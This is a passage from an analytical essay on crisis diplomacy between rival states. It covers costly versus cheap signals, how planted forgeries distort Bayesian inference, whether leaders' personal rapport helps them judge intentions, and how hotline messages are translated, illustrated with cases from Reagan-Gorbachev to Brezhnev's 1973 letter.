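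Robert Jervis drew a related distinction earlier, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A profile of him, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, describes it as a contrast between signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", and indices, which are too costly or too integral to the actor's behavior to fake easily. Jervis's "signals" are close to cheap talk, and his "indices" are closer to what later writers call costly signals. For example, a promise to stay south of the strait is a signal, while whether the ships have loaded ammunition and landing craft is an index. A hotline delivers signals, and a leader usually has to look elsewhere for indices.

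### When words alone can inform

Some political scientists think this picture is too bleak, because governments plainly do learn from each other's private statements. Sartori (2002), for example, argues in *The Might of the Pen* that governments have a reputation to protect. They face each other in repeated disputes, and one that is caught bluffing will find it harder to communicate, and to get what it wants, for some time afterward. A government may therefore tell the truth in one dispute so that it will be believed in later ones.

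Concern for reputation keeps a sender honest when it expects to need its credibility again and values that credibility more than whatever a lie would gain now. Many disputes meet that condition, which gives governments a good reason to keep small assurances accurate. A planned surprise attack probably does not, because the attack will expose the lie within hours anyway, and a government willing to accept the losses of a war is unlikely to be deterred by damage to its reputation. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* describes another kind of reputation, for leaving others alone once they have complied with a demand. A strong state needs this reputation more than a weak one, because power makes its threats more believable and its assurances less so.

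Robert Trager argues that a private message can be credible when being believed carries a risk for the sender. His leading example in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) is from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. No troops moved, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Both governments understood that even a veiled threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's chief enemy. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria.

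In Trager's model, the target of a threat can yield or stand firm, but it can also arm, find allies or strike first. These responses hurt the sender even if it later backs down, which discourages a government that is not determined to fight from making threats freely. The same logic doesn't make reassurances credible, because a target that believes one relaxes, and that helps a government planning to attack. Trager concludes that in some cases a government determined to fight will act like one that is not, in order to catch the other side unprepared.

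A reassurance passes Trager's test only if it gives the other side something to exploit. Southland might admit that its southern coast has no air cover while the fleet is away, or offer a compromise that Northland could accept before demanding more. A peaceful government under threat will hesitate to do either. Trager (2011), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, finds that governments have another way to send a credible message when several issues are on the table, since a government that stresses one issue gives up some of its claim to care about the rest. But there may be only one issue left by the time a leader uses the hotline.

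The archives show that an adversary's words do have some influence on what officials believe. Maddux, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XI-16*, discuss Trager's later book, for which he coded the inferences that British officials drew about other great powers between 1855 and July 1914. Many more of these inferences came from diplomacy than from weapons programs or calculations of military strength. Sartori, one of the reviewers, cautions that a foreign ministry's papers will be full of what diplomats heard, and that officials also write to impress their superiors. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that actions shaped officials' perceptions more than any diplomatic communication did, though private messages were more precise than public ones. Both findings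 can be true, because officials may hear far more words than they see troop movements and still give each troop movement more weight.

### Reassurance by costly steps

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd (2000) shows that two trustworthy governments can reassure each other if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Each can then signal its trustworthiness by taking a conciliatory step that an aggressor would not want to take.

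How large should the step be? Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a version of Kydd's model in which two players meet twice and each time choose to cooperate or defect. Neither knows whether the other is peaceful or hostile. In the second round they earn the following amounts:

| Player's type and choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
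| Peaceful, cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| Peaceful, defects | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Hostile, cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
| Hostile, defects | $1.00 | $0.33 |

Payoffs in the first round are the same amounts multiplied by α, which sets the size of the opening step. Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. If the game had only one round, nobody should cooperate. A peaceful player would gain a third of a dollar by cooperating with a peaceful partner and lose a third of a dollar by cooperating with a hostile one, and the partner is twice as likely to be hostile as peaceful.

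With two rounds, an opening step can separate the types. A hostile player who fakes cooperation gives up α/3 in the first round to try to gain 2/3 in the second by cheating a peaceful partner. The chance of meeting such a partner is 1/3, so the expected gain is 2/9, and faking is worthwhile only if α is below 2/3. A peaceful player who cooperates expects to lose α/9 in the first round and gain 2/9 in the second, so cooperating is worthwhile if α is below 2. Peaceful players therefore cooperate and hostile ones do not when α is between 2/3 and 2. If the step is smaller, hostile players fake cooperation too, and if it is larger, even peaceful players find it too dangerous. Kydd argues that a suitable range always exists, however little the two sides trust each other.

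Laboratory results support the mechanism but give less support to optimism about avoiding conflict. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the game repeatedly for money at Purdue University. When the stakes, α, were 0.2, peaceful players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative opening moves. When α was 2, they made nearly 85%. Players' trust after seeing a cooperative move also rose with the stakes. But when trust began at one in three, pairs of peaceful players still ended up in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at stakes of 0.4 to 1. These results may not carry over from students playing for a dollar to heads of government, but a crisis also begins with low trust, and a leader has much more to lose.

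Steps that require a sacrifice also take time. The usual example is Mikhail Gorbachev's reassurance of the West, which took years and included the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. In a crisis, leaders may have only hours. A government can recall a fleet or stand down aircraft in that time, but it may not dare to if it sees bombers on alert against it.

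The receiver also has to recognize the cost. In the roundtable on Trager's book, the political scientist Marcus Holmes recalls President Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel in 1977. The visit was a very costly signal by Fearon's standard, since Sadat's foreign minister resigned over it and the Arab League expelled Egypt. Israeli defense officials nevertheless worried that it was a trick, and it did not convince Menachem Begin, the Israeli leader it was meant to persuade, that Sadat wanted peace.

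### Claims the receiver can check

A receiver who can check a claim does not have to estimate the sender's honesty or costs. The Soviets could check Lyndon Johnson's 1967 message about the American carriers, for example, because their ships were watching the carriers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of theory, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. In that case even silence is informative, because senders with good news prove it and the receiver therefore suspects anyone who stays quiet. This gives senders with middling news a reason to prove theirs too.

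This chain reaction is weaker between rival militaries. Southland may refuse to show where its submarines are because it is hiding an attack or because it always keeps their locations secret, so Northland can't treat the refusal as proof of an attack.

A claim can also be true and easy to check but still be weak evidence of peaceful intent. Southland could truthfully say "Our landing ships are in port tonight" even if it planned to sail at dawn. By Bayes' rule, this claim should hardly change Northland's belief, because an attacker could make it truthfully almost as often as a peaceful government could. "Our ships will turn south at the lighthouse and stay at least fifty miles from the island" is much better evidence, because a fleet on its way to seize the island would have to break the promise in view of Northland's radar. But Northland can use this check only if its bombers don't have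 to leave before the ships reach the lighthouse.

In a crisis between states with good satellites and radar, reassurances about ships, aircraft and large bodies of troops will often meet these conditions, but reassurances about orders, plans or cyber operations rarely will. Someone also has to be willing to look. The Soviet ambassador could have checked Eshkol's claim by touring the Syrian border, but he declined the invitation. Submitting to checks can also require some trust. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* argues that Gorbachev accepted verification of the missile treaty only after his view of American intentions had begun to change, since inspection exposes the side that permits it.

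### When someone has planted the belief

A manipulator who wants a war can add to a leader's ordinary uncertainty in several ways, and the forged order in the Northland example combines most of them. First, it looks like one of Jervis's indices. Northland's spies appear to have stolen it, so the president assumes that Southland never meant anyone to see it. But Southland's denial is a signal, sent deliberately to influence the president, so a sensible president will give more weight to the forgery.

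The forgery can also change what the president expects a guilty Southland to do. If the fake order describes the exercise as a cover story, Southland's honest explanation matches the supposed attack plan. The table uses the same formula as before and still assumes a 95% chance that a peaceful Southland would send each message. The last column shows the result if the forger has been more successful and the president starts out 95% sure of an attack.

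| What Northland receives | Chance that an attacker would send it, in the president's view | Belief in attack, from 60% | Belief in attack, from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial that the forgery predicted | 99% | 61% | 95% |
| An ordinary denial | 90% | 59% | 95% |
| Ships return to port, but the forgery called this a ruse | 60% | 49% | 92% |
| Ships return to port | 10% | 14% | 67% |
| A check that an attacker would almost certainly fail | 1% | 2% | 17% |

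In the first row, the denial makes the president slightly more certain of an attack. In the third row, a forger who anticipates a costly signal can remove most of its effect without interfering with the ships. A president who starts out 95% sure of an attack will still think one more likely than not after seeing the fleet go home.

The July 1914 crisis resembled the first row, except that nobody planted the belief and the messages were warnings instead of denials. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon finds that such statements had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. The Russian warning was sincere, but because Jagow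 had predicted bluster, Berlin already had an explanation for it when it arrived.

A direct line still has one advantage over a satellite photograph because the leader can use it to ask questions. Unprompted, Southland has to guess which fact would calm Northland, and it may well guess wrong. If Northland's president describes the accusation, Southland can answer it, and the president can choose the test, such as asking Southland to keep its fleet fifty miles from the island until noon. The forger does not control where the real ships go. Intelligence officers will reasonably object that describing the order could expose the source who supplied it. Yarhi-Milo also predicts that political leaders and intelligence agencies will differ over which indicators they find credible, so they may not agree on what would count as an answer.

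Before the message goes out, the president's advisers should try to name something that a peaceful Southland would do and an attacking one would not. If they can't, every possible reply will fit the planted story, and another call will not weaken it. If they can name something, such as a turn at the lighthouse, they have a question worth sending, because the answer could expose the forgery.

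## Does knowing the other leader personally help?

If the presidents of Northland and Southland had once spent an afternoon together, Northland's president would feel able to judge the person sending him a message over the hotline. Hall and Yarhi-Milo argue in *The Personal Touch* that real leaders rely on their personal impressions of each other, as well as on costly signals, as credible evidence of sincerity. The theory of cheap talk gives them little reason to rely on these impressions, since a dishonest leader can also be likeable.

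Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that leaders are right to think meeting in person helps, because the human brain has dedicated processes for reading intentions from the cues people give face to face. Leaders who meet can therefore be surer of each other's intentions than bargaining models predict, even when they have strong reasons for distrust. His evidence comes largely from neuroscience, especially research on mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. According to a review by de Posch (2018), his later book describes a mirror system that intuitively simulates other people's intentions.

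In this research, "intention" means the immediate purpose of a physical action. In one experiment that Holmes cites, monkeys watched a person pick up food either to eat it or to put it in a container, and some of the monkeys' brain cells responded differently to the two. Guessing that kind of purpose is very different from guessing whether a politician will keep a promise months later.

In *Trusting Enemies*, the subject of a symposium by Jervis, Stein and colleagues (*Roundtable XI-4*, 2019), Nicholas Wheeler distinguishes calculated trust, in which a leader weighs the risk of betrayal, from "bonding trust," in which two leaders come to care about each other's security and stop calculating. He thinks leaders must form this bond before they can read each other's peaceful signals correctly. In his theory, bonding requires leaders to meet in person and to be able to accept that the enemy may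 be acting out of fear, including fear caused by their own actions.

Wheeler used archives and interviews to study three cases, and only Reagan and Gorbachev both formed a bond and reached an agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other at Lahore in 1999, but Pakistan's generals undid what they had achieved. Barack Obama and Iran's supreme leader never met. Janice Gross Stein, one of Wheeler's reviewers, calls the conditions "extraordinarily demanding." She also points out that Anwar Sadat and Menachem Begin disliked each other intensely, yet their countries made a peace that has lasted for decades.

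The best evidence of how leaders judge an adversary is archival. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) used more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to study how officials assessed an adversary's long-term intentions. Her cases are British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Political leaders repeatedly cited what they had noticed in private meetings, including tone of voice and mood, while intelligence services relied mostly on weapons counts. Carter's intelligence chief, Stansfield Turner, recalled that when he briefed the president, he had to allow for Carter having met Leonid Brezhnev when he himself had not. But Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not judge whether anyone's assessment was correct.

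### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan spent his first term saying that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world, and in March 1983 he called it an "evil empire." That November the KGB warned the Kremlin that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for a surprise attack. Hunt and Reynolds write in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988* that the Soviet reaction shocked Reagan and prompted an unusually conciliatory speech in January 1984. He also hated nuclear weapons and wanted to abolish them.

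Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, needed to cut military spending that was ruining the Soviet economy. He feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, would let the United States strike first. He complained to Reagan about leaders who talk in "two languages," one in private and one in public.

Reagan and Gorbachev first met at Geneva in November 1985. They argued in the formal sessions, and Gorbachev asked whether the Americans thought his side were idiots. They got on much better than either had expected when they talked in a pool house with only their interpreters present. Reagan told his chief of staff that evening, "You could almost get to like the guy," and Gorbachev later spoke of a "spark of electric mutual trust."

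Reagan's opinion of Soviet intentions changed much more slowly than his opinion of Gorbachev.

| Date | Meeting or Soviet step | Reagan on Soviet intentions |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Geneva summit | In December, he has yet to see a break with past Soviet behavior |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit | That year, he has "no illusions" about the Soviets |
| April 1987 | Gorbachev agrees to scrap intermediate-range missiles worldwide | In May, he tells a friend privately that it is still an "evil empire" |
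| December 1987 | Washington summit; both leaders sign the missile treaty | During 1987, he begins to attribute expansionism to earlier Soviet leaders |
| April–June 1988 | Troops start leaving Afghanistan; Moscow summit | "Evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era" |

The two leaders could also like each other and still misjudge each other's terms. At Reykjavik they nearly agreed on deep nuclear cuts, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to "laboratories" and Reagan refused. On 30 October 1986 the Politburo decided that it could accept testing anywhere except in space, but it would not tell the Americans until they defined "laboratory." Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted to discuss exactly which tests the existing treaty allowed. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, blocked him, so Moscow never revealed its new position.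 Hunt and Reynolds describe a rapport that survived these failures, but it did not help Reagan discover that the Soviet position on the main obstacle had changed.

Soviet concessions broke the deadlock. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a missile agreement conditional on limits to SDI. He then agreed to more intrusive inspections than Washington would accept in return, and to a treaty under which the Soviet Union dismantled more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In September his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Shultz in confidence that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. Shultz believed him before any withdrawal began because he had come to trust Shevardnadze personally, and the troops did later leave.

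If the meetings alone had been enough, Reagan should have changed his mind in 1985 or 1986. But the concessions did not persuade everyone who saw them either. Weinberger, who had spent much less time with Soviet leaders, thought that even the retreat from Afghanistan did not prove Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, and an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall fell still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the meetings, because Weinberger began as more of a hawk than Reagan and the analysts tended to judge intentions from weapons.

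Yarhi-Milo concludes that Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev gave him a context for understanding the concessions. That seems right, although the dates suggest that the concessions mattered more than the impressions. The meetings also let Reagan ask for particular things and see whether he got them. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he took it as evidence of "real deeds from Moscow."

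Reagan's own account of his change of heart calls for some caution. It comes partly from a memoir, where a politician has reason to praise his own judgment of people. Gorbachev had also asked him through a back channel in March 1988 to say publicly that the "evil empire" was in the past. And Reagan may have relied on personal impressions partly because he was weak on detail. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) cites the Soviet specialist Richard Pipes, who thought Reagan sometimes seemed "really lost" in National Security Council meetings.

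### Munich and Vienna

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, was just as confident about Adolf Hitler. They met three times in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland. After the first meeting Chamberlain wrote to his sister that, despite the "hardness & ruthlessness" in Hitler's face, he seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler, and he accepted Hitler's assurance that he did not want the rest of Czechoslovakia. Some ministers gave more weight to Hitler's record of broken promises. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, said that Hitler "had given us nothing."

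Halifax had noticed that Hitler gave up nothing. This is the main difference from the later Reagan case, in which Gorbachev gave up things that a Soviet Union bent on expansion would have wanted to keep. Knowing German leaders well did not make Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, a better judge of them. He was still vouching for Hitler's word on 9 March 1939, six days before German troops entered Prague. The military's arms-counting was not a reliable alternative either, since in April 1938 the chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

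Nikita Khrushchev seems to have made the opposite mistake when he met John F. Kennedy at Vienna in June 1961. The young president had just let the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba fail, and Khrushchev bullied him for two days over Berlin. Khrushchev told an aide that Kennedy was inexperienced, even immature. Kennedy told the journalist James Reston afterward that Khrushchev probably thought he had no guts, but sixteen months later Kennedy was willing to blockade Cuba.

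Historians disagree about how much the impression from Vienna encouraged Khrushchev to send the missiles, because he also wanted to protect Cuba and to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range weapons. Still, he misjudged Kennedy without being lied to. He saw Kennedy perform badly over two days and thought this showed how Kennedy would act under a different kind of pressure.

### How well people detect lies

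Laboratory research gives leaders little reason to trust their ability to tell when another leader is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of 206 papers, with 24,483 judges. People who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special equipment or training were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. People whose jobs involved detecting deception did no better than anyone else.

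Suppose that Northland's president is 60% sure of an attack, meets Southland's president and finds him honest. At those rates, 53% of liars would make that impression, and so would 61% of people telling the truth. By Bayes' rule:

P(attack | seems honest) = (0.53 × 0.60) / (0.53 × 0.60 + 0.61 × 0.40) ≈ 0.57

A good impression should therefore lower the president's belief by about three percentage points. Chamberlain changed British policy on the strength of one.

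A later meta-analysis, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Bond, finds that people fail to detect lies mainly because liars give few reliable signs. If so, teaching leaders what to look for would not help much.

Holmes and Wheeler could fairly reply that most of these experiments used strangers, short statements and low stakes, while Reagan and Gorbachev talked for many hours over two and a half years. Long acquaintance does let a leader compare promises with what happens next. But Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to think the person they are talking to is honest, so a meeting may increase trust without improving judgment. They also found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive, which would count against an honest leader in a crisis.

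Wheeler accepts that a leader can exploit this trust. He and Holmes call it "fake bonding" when a leader feigns friendship, perhaps to lull the other into concessions. In the roundtable, Wheeler raises this possibility about Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, who met in Singapore in June 2018. Trump said "I do trust him" and suspended military exercises with South Korea. Kim refrained from nuclear and long-range missile tests for a time, but their next summit failed, and Kim kept his weapons. Without private records, Wheeler could not tell whether the bond was real.

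### When one of the two leaves

The same doubt applies to Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping in 2026. To the extent that calm between the United States and China depends on how the two men get along, it depends on both staying in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the US Constitution bars him from winning another. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi could still be in office when Trump is replaced by a successor who may never have met him.

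That successor would inherit whatever the two governments have put in writing, including anything on crisis lines, but not Trump's impression of Xi. The handover from Reagan to George H. W. Bush is in some ways an encouraging precedent, since Bush was from the same party and had been Reagan's vice president. Bush still paused for months in 1989 to review policy toward Moscow. Wheeler notes that even after a friendly summit with Gorbachev at Malta that December, Bush kept weighing the risk that Gorbachev would use force in the Baltic republics. The treaty and its inspections continued in the meantime. A new president who distrusted Xi, or who had campaigned against Trump's closeness to him, would probably have more trust to build than Bush did.

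### Rapport over a text link

Leaders can build rapport while speaking only through interpreters, as Reagan and Gorbachev did. The formal sessions at Geneva used simultaneous interpretation, which connected words more naturally to body language but also made the arguments more heated, because Gorbachev could interrupt before Reagan's interpreter had finished.

Intentions are harder to judge from text than in person. Wong (2016) argues that face-to-face diplomacy conveys expressions of intention that impersonal channels lose, weaken or distort. Holmes said in William & Mary's *FaceTime vs. face time* that the understanding and trust people build in person are really hard to replicate by other means. That is probably true of trust, but the lack of face-to-face contact may matter less for catching lies, since people in Bond and DePaulo's studies detected lies better when they could hear the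 speaker than when they could only see them, and did not do very well in either case.

Two leaders who already know each other can still convey something personal in writing. Early in 1986, Reagan was annoyed that Gorbachev had publicized a disarmament plan with only a day's warning, so he stopped writing his letters to Gorbachev by hand. He wanted Gorbachev to notice the change without being told. Such a signal depends on the earlier handwritten letters and could not be sent in a typed hotline message.

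Leaders can also manage a crisis without knowing each other personally. Johnson and Kosygin had never met when they used the hotline during the Six-Day War in June 1967. Johnson relied on Thompson, who had spent years dealing with Soviet leaders, to judge the Soviet threat on the last morning of the war.

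## Who translates and interprets a message before the leader acts on it?

Several people handled Kosygin's threat in June 1967 before Johnson answered it, and Thompson was the last. A president who reads no Russian depends on intermediaries, the people or systems that handle a message between its sender and its recipient. Some translate the message into English, and others tell the president what they think it means.

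### From the terminal to the president

Messages from Moscow arrive at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), six teams of two staff the terminal in eight-hour shifts, each under an officer called the Presidential Translator. When a real message comes in, the team locks the doors and answers directly to the president.

The translator first makes a sight translation to judge how urgent the message is. If it is very urgent, the president gets a call on a secure line and hears an oral translation. Otherwise the translator sends a rough written version to the White House and later prepares the official one with State Department linguists. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reports that the duty officer alerts the White House Situation Room as soon as a message starts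 to arrive, and that translating an official message had usually taken about ten minutes. The Situation Room receives both the Russian text and the English, so a second reader can check the translation against the original, as Thompson did in 1967.

When a message points to an imminent disaster, such as an accidental nuclear strike, the Pentagon team may telephone its gist to the Situation Room's duty officer, who briefs the president before the written translation is finished. This is sensible for a message such as "one of our missiles has gone off course," which is hard to summarize wrongly. It would be riskier for a long letter that mixes an offer with a warning, because the translator would have to decide within a minute or two which was the main point.

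A protocol that took effect on 30 March 1977 lets the two governments avoid translating under pressure in a few of the worst emergencies. Either side can send a code word and a number, and both already hold the full text that each number stands for.

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may have involved a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | The sender's missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
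| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with the sender's warning systems or related communications |
| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone astray and may leave the sender's territory |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants an explanation |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and the sender wants to prevent a misreading of its own actions |

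The codes save time and remove most of the risk of a wrong word, but the recipient may still not believe the message, and the details that follow still need a translator.

The teams practice on the hourly test messages. The Pentagon has sent the rules of golf, which tested Soviet translators well because the Soviets did not play the game, according to the Associated Press's *Hot Line: Superpowers Chat of War, Golf, Salt* (1985). In 1977 the Department of Defense did not know how a real message got from the Moscow terminal to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, only that it seemed to get there extremely fast. An American president therefore had little idea who would explain his words to Brezhnev.

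### When the translation is the problem

One man interviewed for the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* said that if you don't know the other language, a message can "shift with the translator's biases." The usual example is from July 1945. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender or face destruction. Two days later Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the demand, a word that usually means to ignore something, often with contempt. Some writers argue that Suzuki meant only to withhold comment while Tokyo waited to hear whether Moscow would mediate. Japan's own news agency translated the word as "ignore." Western newspapers reported that Japan had rejected the ultimatum, and on 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima.

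Blaming the translator for the atomic bombings goes too far. "Ignore" is an ordinary translation of *mokusatsu*, the word Prime Minister Suzuki used in response to the Potsdam ultimatum, and he also said that Japan would fight on. The American order to use the atomic bombs is dated 25 July, the day before the ultimatum. Washington was also reading Japan's diplomatic cables, in which the foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender. A milder word might have given President Truman a reason to wait, but there is little sign that he wanted one.

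In the second well-known case, Khrushchev told Western diplomats in Moscow in November 1956, "We will bury you." His interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, had translated the Russian word for word. Khrushchev later explained that he meant communism would outlast capitalism, but many Americans heard a threat to kill them. Whether the translation was an error is debatable. "We will outlive you" would have been closer to what Khrushchev said he meant, but Sukhodrev would have had to guess that meaning on the spot and could have guessed wrong. The phrase remained associated with Khrushchev for years, though it is hard to trace any particular American decision to it.

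Both remarks were spoken in public. The hotline's printed messages at least avoid misunderstandings by simultaneous interpreters, as Cryptolog, an internal journal of the US National Security Agency, points out. They help less with the harder task of working out what the sender intends, which the president's advisers usually do.

### Two letters from Khrushchev

On the evening of 26 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers received a long, emotional letter from Khrushchev that had been delayed in transmission. It suggested that the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy secretly recorded his meetings that day, so historians can follow the argument about which letter to answer.

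McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought that Khrushchev had written the first letter himself and that hard-line colleagues had overruled him in the second. Kennedy took the second letter as the real Soviet position because it was later and public. He thought most of the world would consider the trade fair, and he doubted that Khrushchev would now accept less.

Thompson told Kennedy he disagreed. He had come home that summer after five years as ambassador in Moscow and knew Khrushchev well. He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion, and that a promise not to invade might still be enough. Kennedy's reply took up the terms of the first letter and left out the missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the next day.

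Thompson gave Kennedy a sense of what Khrushchev could present at home as a success, which no translation of either letter could have supplied. But the outcome does not prove that the promise not to invade Cuba would have been enough by itself, because Kennedy also let Khrushchev know privately that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Soviet records opened after the Cold War count against Bundy's theory. They indicate that Khrushchev dictated the second letter himself, having decided that an American attack was less likely than he had feared and that he could ask for more.

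### Brezhnev's letter

President Nixon was not in the room on 24 October 1973 when his advisers discussed an alarming letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October, and Washington and Moscow had arranged a ceasefire for the 22nd, but Israel kept fighting and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Brezhnev protested in hotline messages, which the National Security Archive lists separately from the letter. The letter came through the Soviet embassy. At 9:35 p.m. the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read it over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. The White House recorded receiving the written text at 10 p.m.

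In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Washington found this impossible, Moscow would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally." Read literally, this commits the Soviet Union only to considering unilateral steps, and it lacks the phrase "including military" that made Kosygin's 1967 warning so plain. But the joint steps Brezhnev had just proposed were military, so the natural reading is that he might send troops alone. He then returned to the merits of acting together.

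Kissinger also read a good deal into the letter's tone. In his memoirs he called the salutation, "Mr. President," peremptory, and said that the letter ended by "demanding" an immediate and clear reply. The sentence in the letter is "I will appreciate immediate and clear reply from you," followed by "Respectfully." He may have been right that the tone had cooled, since the Associated Press quotes a hotline message from Brezhnev late in the same war that began "Esteemed Mr. President." But the tone is weak evidence, because the English copy in the American archives reads like a hurried translation, which can make a polite writer sound curt. The copy gives the wrong month for the UN's ceasefire resolutions and includes the puzzling sentence "It is necessary to adhere without delay."

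By about 9:50, before the written text had arrived, Kissinger had told Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, that they would have to "go to the mat on this one." He asked whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. Nixon had been distraught on the telephone that evening about the Watergate scandal, which threatened to end his presidency. The OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Pentagon history, describes what followed. A small group of unelected officials met in the Situation Room at about 10:40, and at 11:41 they put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3, the highest readiness for war with the Soviet Union since the Cuban crisis. They also moved two aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division.

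The same history compares what the group assumed with what later evidence indicated.

| Question | What the advisers thought | What later evidence indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Who was behind the threat? | Kissinger suspected that hard-liners had forced Brezhnev's hand | Brezhnev added it himself, as a bluff |
| Why did it come now? | Moscow was exploiting Nixon's weakness over Watergate | The Kremlin barely understood Watergate; Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had let Israel keep fighting |
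| Would Soviet troops go to Egypt? | They might arrive the next morning | Moscow had no serious plans for intervention |
| Would Moscow notice the alert? | Perhaps not soon enough | Soviet intelligence detected it at once |

The advisers correctly read the sentence as a threat but were wrong about most of the reasons for it. Kissinger repeated Bundy's mistake about hard-liners in his version.

They had other evidence besides the letter. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and the Soviet airlift of supplies had stopped, which might have meant that the planes were about to carry troops. Analysts still disagree about what the evidence showed. According to JTA, CIA briefings declassified later point to a suspected shipment of Soviet nuclear weapons to Egypt as the reason for the U.S. alert, and Sergey Radchenko also stresses the suspected shipment in *The New York Times*. But Quandt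 (2023), who was on the National Security Council staff at the time, writes in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger later said he had considered such a shipment unlikely. Goodman (2023), who worked on the CIA's task force for the war, insists in *The Russian influence and Israel* that no intelligence supported the idea of a Soviet intervention.

Kissinger had also told Israel's leaders that Washington would not protest violently if they went on fighting for a while after the deadline, though he later said that they went much further than he had expected. Knowing about this assurance would have helped the others interpret the letter, but Schlesinger did not know about it, and Quandt infers that Nixon did not either. At the meeting, Kissinger did mention that the Soviets might sincerely feel deceived by Israel's violations, which was close to the truth,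 but his listeners did not know that he had helped to undermine the arrangement the Soviets were complaining about.

### How Moscow read the alert

The Politburo met at 11:30 a.m. in Moscow (4:30 a.m. in Washington), more than an hour before the Americans sent their written reply. Victor Israelyan, a Foreign Ministry official who attended, described the meeting in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* (1993). Brezhnev asked indignantly, "What has that to do with the letter which I sent to Nixon?" and maintained that the letter was mainly about joint action. His reaction is hard to reconcile with the evidence that he had added the threat himself, unless he thought such a cautiously worded bluff would worry the Americans without frightening them.

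The defense minister wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men, and the head of the KGB thought Moscow should answer mobilization with mobilization. Brezhnev suggested not responding. He said Nixon was too nervous and they should let him cool down. Most of the Politburo agreed, unaware that Nixon had been asleep. Israelyan thought the main effect of the alert was to delay one of Brezhnev's speeches by a day. He may have understated the danger, since Radchenko reports that Brezhnev asked his colleagues to consider further military steps.

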